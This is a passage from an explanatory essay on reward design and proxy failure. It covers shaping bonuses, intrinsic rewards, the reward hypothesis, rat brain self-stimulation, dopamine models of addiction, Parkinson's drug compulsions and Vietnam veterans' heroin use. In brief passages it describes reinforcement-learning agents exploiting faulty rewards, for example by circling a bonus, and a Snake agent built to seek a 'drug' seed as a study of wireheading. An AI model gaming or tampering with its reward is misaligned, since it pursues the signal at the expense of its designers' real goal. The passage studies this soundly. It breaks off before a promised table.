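If the common state, the means and the end have potentials of 0, 5 and 10, and γ is 1, then going from the common state to the means earns a bonus of 5, and going on to the end earns another 5. Returning to the common state earns −10, so the bonuses over a full cycle add up to zero. Staying put earns no bonus, because the potential doesn't change. An agent that goes to the means and stays there gets the bonus of 5 only once, which doesn't affect its long-run average reward.

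| What the agent does | True reward per step | With 5 paid at the means | With the shaping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the full cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at the means | −1 | 5 | −1 |

With discounting, the bonuses still cancel, but more slowly. If γ is 0.9, going from the common state to the means gives a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each further step at the means then brings a penalty of 0.5, since 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The discounted total of those penalties is exactly 4.5.

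Ng and colleagues showed that any other form of bonus may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. One was the cyclist's bonus, which rewarded approaching the destination but did not equally penalise riding away.

The ideal potential is the value function. If the potentials in the example are 0, 97.06 and 99.03, every correct step earns the same average reward, including the bonus. Trying to leave the common state earns 1% of 97.06, which is 0.97. Moving from the means to the end earns −1 + 1.97 = 0.97, and leaving the end earns 100 − 99.03 = 0.97. Staying earns 0 in the common state and −1 at the means. An agent that considered only its next reward would now behave perfectly. The agent got stuck when the learned reward gave it these same values for being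 in a state.

A designer who knew the value function would already have solved the problem, so in practice Φ is a guess. Ng and colleagues give ways to construct one from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals reached so far. A bad guess may slow the agent down, but it can't change which policy is best, because the bonuses still cancel around every loop.

Shaping needs a correct reward to begin with. The bonuses alone add up to zero around every loop, so they give an agent no reason to prefer one routine to another. A program that has learned only the value function from people's choices can't turn that function into a useful reward just by giving bonuses for changes in value.

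The bonus also does less than it may appear to. Many agents learn by keeping an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for these agents, the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting with Q-values based on Φ. The rat in the maze began with every estimate at zero, so a shaping bonus would have been like giving it some hints before its first run.

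*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows that for another large family of methods, which adjust the policy directly, the shaping bonus leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. The guarantee also applies only to potentials that depend on the state. Gupta and colleagues tested bonuses for particular actions on a task where the agent must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, with a top score of 500. When they added a bonus for imitating a good policy directly to the reward, the agent scored 499, but when they used a shaping-style difference of the same bonus, it scored 9. With a bonus for imitating a bad policy, the agent scored 9 when the bonus was added directly and 500 with the shaping-style difference. They explain that when γ is below 1, an agent that qualifies for the bonus at every step gains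 γ times the bonus and loses the full bonus, so it receives a small penalty each time it does the right thing.

Their own method uses an inner process to train the agent on a blend of the true reward and the designer's bonus, and an outer process to adjust the blend according to how well the trained agent does on the true reward alone. The method scored 487 with the good bonus and 476 with the bad one. They also tested it on a grid with a bonus of 50 in the centre and a goal worth 100. This layout can lead an agent to circle the centre, just as the boat circled its targets, but the outer process learned to penalise entering the centre.

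### When a different reward works better

Shaping preserves the designer's goal exactly, but some agents do better with a reward that departs from it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from evolution, where fitness depends on reproduction but animals find many other things rewarding, including food and play. They defined an optimal reward function for an agent with a fixed way of learning, given a range of environments it might live in and a measure of fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent, after all its learning and mistakes, to the highest fitness on average.

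Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the agent had to learn where. Its fitness went up by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps.

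The reward functions that outperformed the best eating-only one all penalised thirst. The most successful gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, along with much larger positive rewards for having eaten. Fitness peaked sharply at a thirst penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but these agents were less fit because not being thirsty was too rewarding.

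Drinking in this experiment is a means to eating, so the best reward treats a means as partly an end. An agent with unlimited time and foresight wouldn't need the penalty, since it could work out that water makes eating possible. A slow learner benefits from a direct reward signal for the means, provided that the reward stays small. The end is also easy to revisit in this world, unlike in the three-state example.

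In a later paper, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that the benefit comes from the agent's limitations. Their agent is a bird in a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. In one experiment, the bird couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square, and couldn't remember where it had already looked.

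Sorg and colleagues compared the designer's own reward, 1 for each worm, with mixtures of that reward and a novelty bonus. The bonus was

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It is 0 for an action that the bird has just repeated and close to 1 for one that it has not tried in a long time. The authors searched for the best mixture, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

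| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for worms and novelty | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird with the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random. This is probably because a planner with a wrong picture of the world can repeat the same useless moves forever, while a bird moving at random eventually finds a worm. The best mixture gave a weight of 0.989 to novelty and 0.147 to worms. With that reward, the bird ate about 65% as many worms as the bird with a memory.

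This reward easily meets the *net improvement* standard set out at the start. It would almost certainly fail *same optimum*, since a bird that maximised it perfectly would care more about varying its route than about eating. The reward helps because the bird's abilities are limited. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The best mixture helped most at intermediate depths, where it was sometimes as good as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, the most the grid requires. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that agents without limits gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

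If they are right, a reward chosen for a weak agent may need to change as the agent improves, because a stronger agent gains less from the extra rewards and is better at exploiting them. Searching for a good reward also requires a way to measure the real goal. Singh and colleagues could count meals, and Sorg and colleagues could count worms, in thousands of simulated lives. In nature, survival and reproduction serve as the measure.

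### Which goals fit into a reward?

All these methods assume there is a true reward to aim for. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when this is true.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They then prove that a reward can express the goal exactly when the preferences obey five rules. Four of these are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

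- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

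These four guarantee that a single number u can measure how good each history is. One could then define the reward for each step as the increase in u, but working it out might require a memory of everything that had happened before. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth rule, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible futures and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in how good they are must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. Then

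u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for any history h. This is the discounted return of the first section, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

A night guard who has to alternate between checking two doors breaks the fifth rule. After the guard checks one door, checking the other is better, so the ranking of the same two futures depends on what came before. A reward for the current step alone therefore cannot express the goal. The goal can be expressed if the description of the current situation includes the last door checked. Bowling and colleagues note that similar additions to the state can deal with some goals that penalise risk.

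Limits on an average are more of a problem. Suppose a delivery firm wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging no more than two accidents a year. Plan A delivers 10 parcels an hour with one accident a year, and plan B delivers 14 with three, so the firm prefers A. Plan C delivers 4 with no accidents. If a coin toss decides between A and C, the firm can expect 7 parcels an hour and half an accident a year. A toss between B and C gives 9 parcels and one and a half accidents, which is within the limit, so the firm prefers the toss that includes B. Mixing each plan with C has reversed the firm's preference between A and B, which violates independence, so no single reward can represent its preferences. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such constraints don't always fit the hypothesis.

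Completeness may be the hardest rule to satisfy for social goals. It allows someone to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but it requires them to have some view about how to compare justice with mercy.

Even when preferences obey all five rules, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who sees more than the agent does and sends the agent a signal. But the reward still depends only on what the designer observes, and the officials in Hanoi could not observe the number of rats in the sewers.

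## Rats and mice that work for dopamine

The designers in the last section could choose any reward for their agents. An animal's reward signals come from its own brain. They stand in for goals the brain cannot observe, such as surviving and reproducing, but a researcher can raise them directly with an electrode. James Olds discovered this by accident in late 1953, when he put an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain.

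Olds was a psychologist who had just learned the surgery from Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same Montreal laboratory. They meant to stimulate a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but the electrode went in much further forward. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, attributes the error to inexperience. Olds described what happened next in a 1956 article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back there. The next day, Olds and Milner drew it to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a shock for every step in the right direction.

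Then they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The rat received stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never going on to the food. The layout slightly favoured the stimulation, because the rat came to it first, but the rat could have reached food by walking a little further or turning left.

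### Pressing a lever for current

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) next let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, a region towards the front of the brain. They spent 75% to 92% of their time pressing while the lever delivered current, and 6% to 21% after the experimenter turned the current off. The first rat to try a lever pressed it about once every five seconds for half an hour. Once the current stopped, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

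Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives rates for many more sites. Rats pressed a lever that did nothing about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in front of the only opening in the box, and then about five times an hour or less. When the lever stimulated a rewarding site, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, they often pressed 5,000 times an hour, and the highest rate at any site was 7,000. In an early survey of 76 points in the midbrain and forebrain, rats worked for stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11.

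Fast pressing might have been just a compulsive movement in a small box, so Olds also had hungry rats run through a maze for stimulation. The first run of each day, before any stimulation, took more than 100 seconds on the first day, about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. The rats were evidently hurrying towards something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation put up with far more painful shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without eating.

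Whether a rat became sated depended on where its electrode was. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times in total whether it had the lever for one hour a day or for 24 hours.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats one bar for food and another for brain stimulation. The food bar worked for only a short period each day, and some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that time on the stimulation bar that they starved. A rat with food available all day would have had time for both, but pursuing the signal left these rats worse off, so it clearly failed the standard of net improvement.

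A 1962 experiment helps explain why the stimulation could compete with food. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* reports that every rat that began to eat when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate. These rats often pressed much more when they were deprived of food. The electrode was apparently activating circuits that normally make eating rewarding, so hunger made the rats work harder for the current even though it could not feed them.

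Olds's current excited cells up to at least half a millimetre from the electrode's tip, so his experiments could not show which cells produced the reward. Later research gave a central role to neurons that release dopamine. Nearly all addictive drugs also raise dopamine, directly or indirectly.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine bursts can shift from a reward to the cue that predicts it. Levy (2013), in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, describes experiments in which Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to press a lever after a cue to get juice. At first, the neurons responded strongly when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys knew the task, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice.

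The error in temporal-difference learning behaves in the same way. It is the gap between what a step brought and what the learner expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the estimated value of the state that the animal has just left, and V(s′) is the estimate for the next one. The rat in the maze from the first section got 3 pellets on leaving the second chamber. The error at that moment is 3 on the first run, 1.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third, because each run moves the estimate half the remaining distance to 3. Eventually the pellets produce no error. If a bell rang unexpectedly before each run, the error would come at the bell instead. If the pellets were missing one day, the error when the rat left the second chamber would be −3.

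On this account, a burst of dopamine signals to the rest of the brain that things have turned out better than expected, and the brain raises its estimates of value accordingly. A familiar meal produces no burst, even though it is just as nourishing as before.

Dopamine does not match prediction error perfectly. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, note that many recent experiments have found dopamine signals that continue, and often ramp up, as an animal approaches a reward it should by then expect. Some researchers interpret these signals as a more complicated kind of prediction error, and others as a different signal altogether. Levy also mentions mice that are genetically modified so that they cannot make dopamine, yet seem to learn normally about rewards.

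### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Robinson have a different theory, in which dopamine drives what they call "wanting", the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward. The two usually occur together, but they depend on separate mechanisms. Regier (2026), in *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*, summarises the theory as saying that dopamine produces wanting and the brain's own opioids produce liking. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, for instance, and Berridge and Robinson found that they still do so after losing nearly all their dopamine in the relevant brain areas, even though such rats no longer go and get food.

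This distinction makes self-stimulation harder to interpret. Norgren writes that the public quickly associated Olds's discovery with pleasure, but a count of lever presses measures only wanting. A rat that presses 5,000 times an hour may or may not be enjoying itself. It could be neglecting both its survival and its pleasure, the two goals we might plausibly attribute to it.

The two theories also disagree about what goes wrong when an animal takes drugs. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the animal learns to overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. The drug and its cues may instead attract the animal more and more if dopamine produces wanting, even though the animal has learned correctly how good the drug is. Levy observes that on either theory, some part of the brain misrepresents the drug's value.

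### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In 2004, Redish turned the prediction-error theory into a model of addiction. A natural reward produces a smaller error each time, until the animal fully expects it and stops learning. A drug that acts chemically on dopamine might produce a burst whether the animal expects it or not. Redish therefore added a surge, D, and assumed that no prediction could cancel it. If nothing of value follows the drug, the error is

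δ = max(r + D − V, D)

where r is the drug's ordinary reward and V is the value that the animal has learned so far. The error can shrink as V rises, but it can never fall below D.

Suppose r is 1, D is 0.5 and the animal raises V by a tenth of the error after each use. For comparison, take an ordinary learner that receives a natural reward of 1.5.

| Number of uses | Value learned by the ordinary learner | Value learned in Redish's model |
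|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 5.48 |

The ordinary learner and Redish's model give the same results for the first 11 uses. By then V has passed 1, so in Redish's model the error stays at 0.5 and V rises by 0.05 with every further use. The ordinary learner's V settles at 1.5.

In the models of the last two sections, the optimiser correctly maximised a faulty reward. Here, the estimate is wrong, because the drug never delivers close to 5.48, even if the surge counts as reward. The model also helps explain relapse. The animal revises its estimate only when it takes the drug, so a month without the drug leaves the estimate as high as before.

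The first rat with a lever is harder to explain with this model, if brain stimulation produces the same kind of surge as a drug. Half an hour at one press every five seconds is about 360 presses, which would raise V to about 18 with the numbers above. Seven presses without current would then lower V only to about 9, yet the rat gave up after seven. It may have learned faster than the model assumes, or noticed that the situation had changed, so this is only weak evidence that the model is missing something. Other researchers have tested the model's predictions more directly.

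### Learning about a second cue

If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light. Psychologists call this blocking. Prediction error explains it, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from.

Redish's model implies that blocking should not occur with a drug like cocaine. However well the tone predicts the cocaine, the error is still 0.5. If the light gains a tenth of the error at each pairing, its value rises by 0.05 each time. After 20 pairings its value is 1, the most a cue could gain from an ordinary reward of 1.

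Panlilio and colleagues tried this with rats in 2007 and found blocking. A cue that already predicted cocaine kept the rats from learning about a second cue, as happens with food. This is strong evidence against the assumption that learning cannot cancel the surge, at least for cocaine under those conditions. The result does not show that dopamine is unimportant in addiction. Predictions might cancel only part of the surge, or the rats might learn about drug cues partly through some other signal.

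### Drugs against sugar and company

The model also implies that if a drug's value rises with every use, it must eventually exceed the value of any alternative that stays the same. In the example, the drug overtakes an alternative worth 3 after 51 uses.

In 2007, Lenoir and colleagues gave rats a choice between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed the preference, although the model most clearly predicts that rats with such a history will choose the drug. Saccharin has no calories, but rats also preferred sugar to cocaine.

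Company can also be a powerful alternative to drugs. Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press one lever for a drug and another to spend time with a second rat. The rats chose company over methamphetamine and heroin, almost regardless of the dose and how long they had been taking the drug. Even rats that scored high on a test for addiction-like behaviour chose company. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the company or punished the rats for choosing it, so part of the social reward's advantage was that it came immediately.

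Most of the earlier experiments gave animals a lever for the drug and nothing else worth doing. Regier writes that many compounds reduced drug use in animals but failed in people, and that experiments with a single option predicted human results less well than those with an alternative. A rat alone in a bare box may take cocaine because it has nothing better to do, so its cocaine use is weak evidence of how much it would give up for the drug.

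But rats do not always choose the alternative. The rats that starved had a bar for food beside the bar for stimulation, and Olds's hungry rat could have eaten from either arm of the platform. Direct stimulation of the hypothalamus is immediate and, at some sites, produces no satiation, so rats may be less likely to give it up for another reward than to give up an infusion of cocaine. These experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether that explains the rats' choices.

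### When stimulation comes with a shock

Cocaine affects several chemical systems, and Olds's electrodes excited many kinds of cell. In 2015, Pascoli and colleagues isolated the effect of dopamine neurons. They modified these neurons in mice so that light would activate them, then gave the mice a lever that turned on the light. All the mice learned to press the lever, and cues still made them press it after weeks without access.

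When the researchers added a mild foot shock to the stimulation, some of the mice stopped working for it and others carried on. Redish's model does not easily explain the mice that stopped. If a shock worth −2 arrives together with the surge, r drops from 1 to −1, but the error still cannot fall below 0.5 and the value keeps rising. If the shock comes earlier and counts separately, the value still grows without limit and eventually outweighs it. Differences in the size of the surge could explain why some mice take longer to reach that point, but not why a mouse with enough experience would stop.

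In 2018, Pascoli and colleagues found that the mice that persisted had a stronger connection from the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in evaluating options, to the dorsal striatum, which is involved in habits. Strengthening this connection in mice that had stopped pressing made them start again despite the shocks. Weakening it in the persistent mice had the opposite effect.

Activating dopamine neurons was therefore enough to make every mouse work for the stimulation, but whether a mouse kept working when punished also depended on a connection elsewhere in the brain. So a single value raised by a single signal is unlikely to explain compulsive use.

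### A persistent error without a drug

Redish's model also doesn't cover gambling or video games, where no chemical acts directly on dopamine. Shimomura and colleagues propose a way for a persistent error to arise from the habit itself. In their example, someone goes to the same pub after work every day, in about ten steps from clearing the desk to ordering a beer. The beer is worth 1 and each earlier step is worth 3% less than the next, so the first is worth about 0.76. Their model leaves out alcohol's chemical effects.

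An ordinary learner keeps a separate estimate for each step and can revise them one at a time. Shimomura and colleagues suggest that a long habit may sometimes replace these with a cruder scheme, in which the brain represents each step only by its closeness to the beer. The value of step k is then

V(k) = w × 0.97^(10−k)

and the only thing that the learner can adjust is w. As long as the person never resists, w = 1 is exactly right for every step.

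Now suppose the person starts to resist, with a 75% chance of holding back for a moment at each step before the beer. Holding back delays the beer, which produces a small negative error and lowers w. When the beer comes, it is worth more than the lowered w predicts, so the error is positive and w rises again. This repeats indefinitely because no single w suits all the steps once the person's behaviour has changed. With the paper's main settings, the positive error at the beer averages roughly 0.4, whereas it would be zero if each step had its own estimate.

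Anyone who tried to resist and then gave in would get a burst of dopamine for giving in, every time. Shimomura and colleagues also find that punishment after the reward is ineffective under the crude scheme. These results come from simulations, so they establish only that such a mechanism is possible. They do show that the error can persist without a drug forcing it to, because the learner's description of the situation is too simple to correct it.

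### A snake that eats the wrong seeds

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) applied Redish's model to a software agent that plays Snake, a video game in which the player steers a snake to eat seeds. They added a "drug" seed to the usual healthy one and trained the agent by Q-learning, which relies on the Q-values described in the last section. They worked out model settings sufficient for the agent to develop an addictive policy, then produced such policies in three sets of simulations.

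The experiment shows that Redish's mechanism doesn't depend on neurons. A standard learning algorithm will also keep seeking a drug if someone adds a surge of this kind to its errors. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary software agent will develop the problem by itself. Ordinary Q-learning calculates the error from the reward and the current estimates, and that error can shrink to zero. If a designer made the drug seed too rewarding, the agent would still misbehave, but its estimate would level off, as the ordinary learner's did at 1.5.

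The researchers describe their work as a study of wireheading. The comparison is reasonable in that the drug acts on the learning signal instead of providing a reward in the usual way. But the agent did not discover how to tamper with the signal, because its designers put the drug on the board. The simulation also relies on the assumption that Panlilio and colleagues found to be wrong for rats and cocaine, so it is better evidence of what a faulty learning rule can do than of how addiction works in animals.

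### Proxy failure and changed environments

John and colleagues interpret addiction as proxy failure inside the brain. The regulator is the system that decides which behaviour gets priority, and its goal is the organism's fitness or well-being. The agents are the neural representations of possible actions, which compete for limited resources such as attention. The proxy consists of dopamine signals and the connections they strengthen. Taking a drug raises the proxy without advancing the goal, so the brain gives drug-taking higher priority. Repeated use can also make the dopamine system less sensitive, which leads to larger doses and makes everything else seem less worthwhile.

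In the first section's terms, this is closer to reward tampering than to reward hacking. Eating too much sugar is reward hacking, because sugar triggers the reward signal by the usual route, through taste. Cocaine acts directly on the dopamine system, and Olds's lever bypassed the senses.

Levy discusses a different explanation for addiction, a mismatch between the brain and its present environment. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, so it made sense for them to eat as much sweet and fatty food as they could get. Drugs were probably never plentiful enough to cause serious problems before agriculture and cities, so people didn't evolve self-control specific to drugs. They have to rely on general self-control, which is easily exhausted. To the extent that this explains addiction, the brain's mechanisms are working as they evolved to.

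Levy offers this only as a partial explanation, and he thinks it plausible that the dopamine system does malfunction in addiction. He mainly argues that neither possibility makes addiction a brain disease, because the same brain changes impair a person in some environments but not in others.

The mismatch account and John and colleagues' account can be reconciled, because a mechanism can work exactly as it evolved to while its signal stops tracking the goal. John and colleagues themselves describe mismatch as a related idea. It is harder to say whether this is proxy failure in the strict sense, where the proxy gets worse because something is optimising it. People refined and sold sugar and drugs because other people sought them out, so the pursuit of reward helped to change the environment, much as the bounty did in Hanoi. If sugar had become plentiful by chance, the changed environment alone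 would explain the failure. The environment's role and the optimiser's are easy to separate in Olds's laboratory, where he connected the lever to the rat's brain and the rat learned to press it.

John and colleagues also acknowledge an objection from economics. Becker and Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences. If choices define what is good for the chooser, the proxy cannot fail. The rats that starved are a problem for that view, because survival measures the goal independently of what the rat chose. It is much less obvious what a rat loses by choosing cocaine over saccharin, because saccharin would feed it no better.

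Current accounts of addiction treat dopamine as one cause among several. Regier criticises the field for focusing too much on the dopamine system, but accepts that it has a key role. Much of the early evidence came from cocaine and amphetamines, which raise dopamine directly, whereas opioids act mainly on other receptors. He describes a cycle in which drug cues first become too motivating. With repeated use, the brain's stress systems produce a low mood when the drug wears off, and the person takes more to relieve it. Weakened control in the prefrontal cortex then makes it harder to abstain. Regier adds that childhood adversity, poverty and mental illness can all influence how these systems develop and whether someone starts using drugs to cope.

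A drug that relieves withdrawal makes the next hour better than it would otherwise have been, so its high value at that moment need not be a false signal. The harm comes from what further use does over months, so the problem is delay as much as measurement. Pober (2013), in *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind*, doubts that any one mechanism explains addiction to all substances. He cites evidence that cannabis addiction may increase the wanting of other rewards, the opposite of what the wanting theory predicts. If he is right, proxy failure could still describe many addictions, but it would not explain how any one of them works.

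The animal experiments also reveal a gap in John and colleagues' account. They note that early life affects the risk of addiction, and they list conscious self-control and legal and social constraints as limits on this kind of proxy failure. Rats have no laws and probably little conscious self-control, yet nearly all the rats that Lenoir and colleagues tested chose something sweet over cocaine. Another immediate reward restrained them, and treatment programmes can offer people one too.

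## Patients and drug users whose incentives changed

Doctors sometimes change a person's reward signals while treating something else. In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits gradually die. Many patients take a dopamine agonist, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly. It helps them move, but it also activates receptors in the mesolimbic pathways, which are involved in reward. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links this to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating and sexual behaviour, which doctors call impulse control disorders. The patients took the drug because a doctor prescribed it, so a prior taste for drugs can't explain their compulsive behaviour.

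### Compulsions that came with a prescription

Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of the 253 who were taking a dopamine agonist, 15.4% had signs of an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of the 217 who were not. This comparison can't show whether the drug came before the compulsion. A larger survey, described in NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, has the same weakness. With a manufacturer's support, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients picked at random during visits to specialist clinics.

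In a French study, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017) interviewed 411 patients every year for an average of 3.3 years. They found that disorders became more common with higher doses of dopamine agonists and longer treatment. They found no such association for levodopa, another standard drug, which the brain converts to dopamine. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 260 of the patients had no disorder at the start and took an agonist at some point, and 52% of these developed one.

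Disorders remained common even among patients who had cut their agonist dose by more than half. Among patients who stopped taking the drug, the odds of a disorder no longer differed significantly from the odds for patients who had never taken an agonist, and MDedge reports that the compulsions faded gradually.

Nobody assigned these patients to their drugs at random. A doctor who learns that a patient has started gambling will probably lower the dose, so the patients on reduced doses may include many who already had a problem. The rates also depend on what counts as a disorder. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients reported at least one behaviour from a list that included excessive hobbies, but only 4.2% reported pathological gambling. Even so, the compulsions appeared during treatment, increased with the dose and faded after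 patients stopped taking the drug, which is hard to explain unless the drug contributes to them.

One possible mechanism follows from the theory that dopamine signals prediction errors. A loss should produce a dip in dopamine, but an agonist keeps activating the receptors whether the patient wins or loses, so it may hide part of the dip. Imagine a slot machine that costs 1 to play and pays 4 a fifth of the time. The player gains 3 or loses 1, for an average loss of 0.2 per game, and an ordinary learner's estimate would settle around −0.2. If the player learns only half as much from each negative error, the estimate settles where the two pressures balance:

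0.2 × (3 − V) = 0.5 × 0.8 × (V + 1)

This gives V ≈ 0.33, so a losing game now seems worth playing. The French and Luxembourg studies did not test this idea, which also doesn't explain why the drug affects only some patients.

### Soldiers who came home from Vietnam

In 1971, two US congressmen returned from Vietnam claiming that 10% to 15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon feared that the servicemen would bring the problem home. His new drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, proposed testing every soldier's urine before he left Vietnam. Anyone who tested positive for opiates had to go through detoxification, which delayed his return by two weeks. Jaffe also commissioned Lee Robins, who had already run long-term studies of drug use among young Americans, to find out what became of the men.

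*Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reviews her findings. Robins' team randomly sampled 450 enlisted men who returned that September, and drew a second sample of 450 who had tested positive. They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and got urine samples from 92%. The urine results mostly matched what the men had said.

In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After returning, 10% used any heroin and just under 1% became addicted again. Robins, Helzer and colleagues (1998) describe later interviews with 617 men in late 1974. By then about 2% were addicted, and 5% had been addicted at some point in the three years since their return.

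These percentages refer to all returning soldiers, most of whom had never used heroin. If we count the 20% with withdrawal symptoms as the addicted group, roughly one in twenty of them became addicted again in the first year. Doctors expected far worse, because earlier studies of treated heroin addicts in the United States had found that over 90% relapsed within a year. But in those studies, any return to heroin use counted as a relapse. If all the men who used heroin at home came from the addicted group, half of that group used it again. The difference is therefore still large on the fairest comparison, which is at most 50% against more than 90%.

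Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to find at home. But it was weaker and more expensive than in Vietnam, where it was about 90% pure, a day's supply cost $6, and most users smoked it. In the United States, a $20 street bag was about 10% pure, which made injecting the most efficient way to use it. The men said they stayed away from heroin mainly because they feared addiction, ill health and arrest, and because their friends and families strongly disapproved.

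*Addiction as a disorder of belief* (Levy, 2014) emphasises instead that the veterans rarely encountered the cues they had learned to associate with heroin. The study of the veterans cannot separate the effect of cues from the effects of price, purity and family, since all of these changed when the men flew home. Their cannabis use suggests that cues were not the only factor. The men had also left behind the places where they smoked cannabis in Vietnam, yet they went on using it at similar rates. At home, cannabis was widely available and far more acceptable than heroin.

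Points, a blog about the history of drugs and alcohol, credits the veterans' low relapse rate to treatment on demand, methadone and peer support. But Hall and Weier write that very few of the re-addicted veterans sought treatment, and that those who did relapsed as often as other patients. Treatment after the veterans returned home is therefore unlikely to explain why so few became addicted again, though compulsory detoxification may well have helped.

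The veterans were also different from the addicts whom American clinics usually saw. Most had used heroin less than daily, for under a year, and without injecting it. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had a serious alcohol problem, especially those who had used heroin in Vietnam. Some heavy drinkers had apparently switched to heroin while alcohol was hard to get and then switched back. The change of surroundings was therefore a great success in reducing heroin addiction, but probably a smaller one in improving the men's health.

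### Why the nearer reward wins

Most of the costs that the veterans feared, such as addiction and ill health, come after the pleasure of the drug. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, explains much of addiction by how people discount such delays. The reinforcement learning methods described earlier use exponential discounting, in which every extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People and other animals seem to discount more like a hyperbola:

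value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, the first day of delay halves the value of a reward, but the eleventh day reduces the remaining value by only about 8%.

Suppose a person can have 50 on a certain day or 100 three days later. The table compares hyperbolic discounting (k = 1) with exponential discounting (a factor of 0.9 per day).

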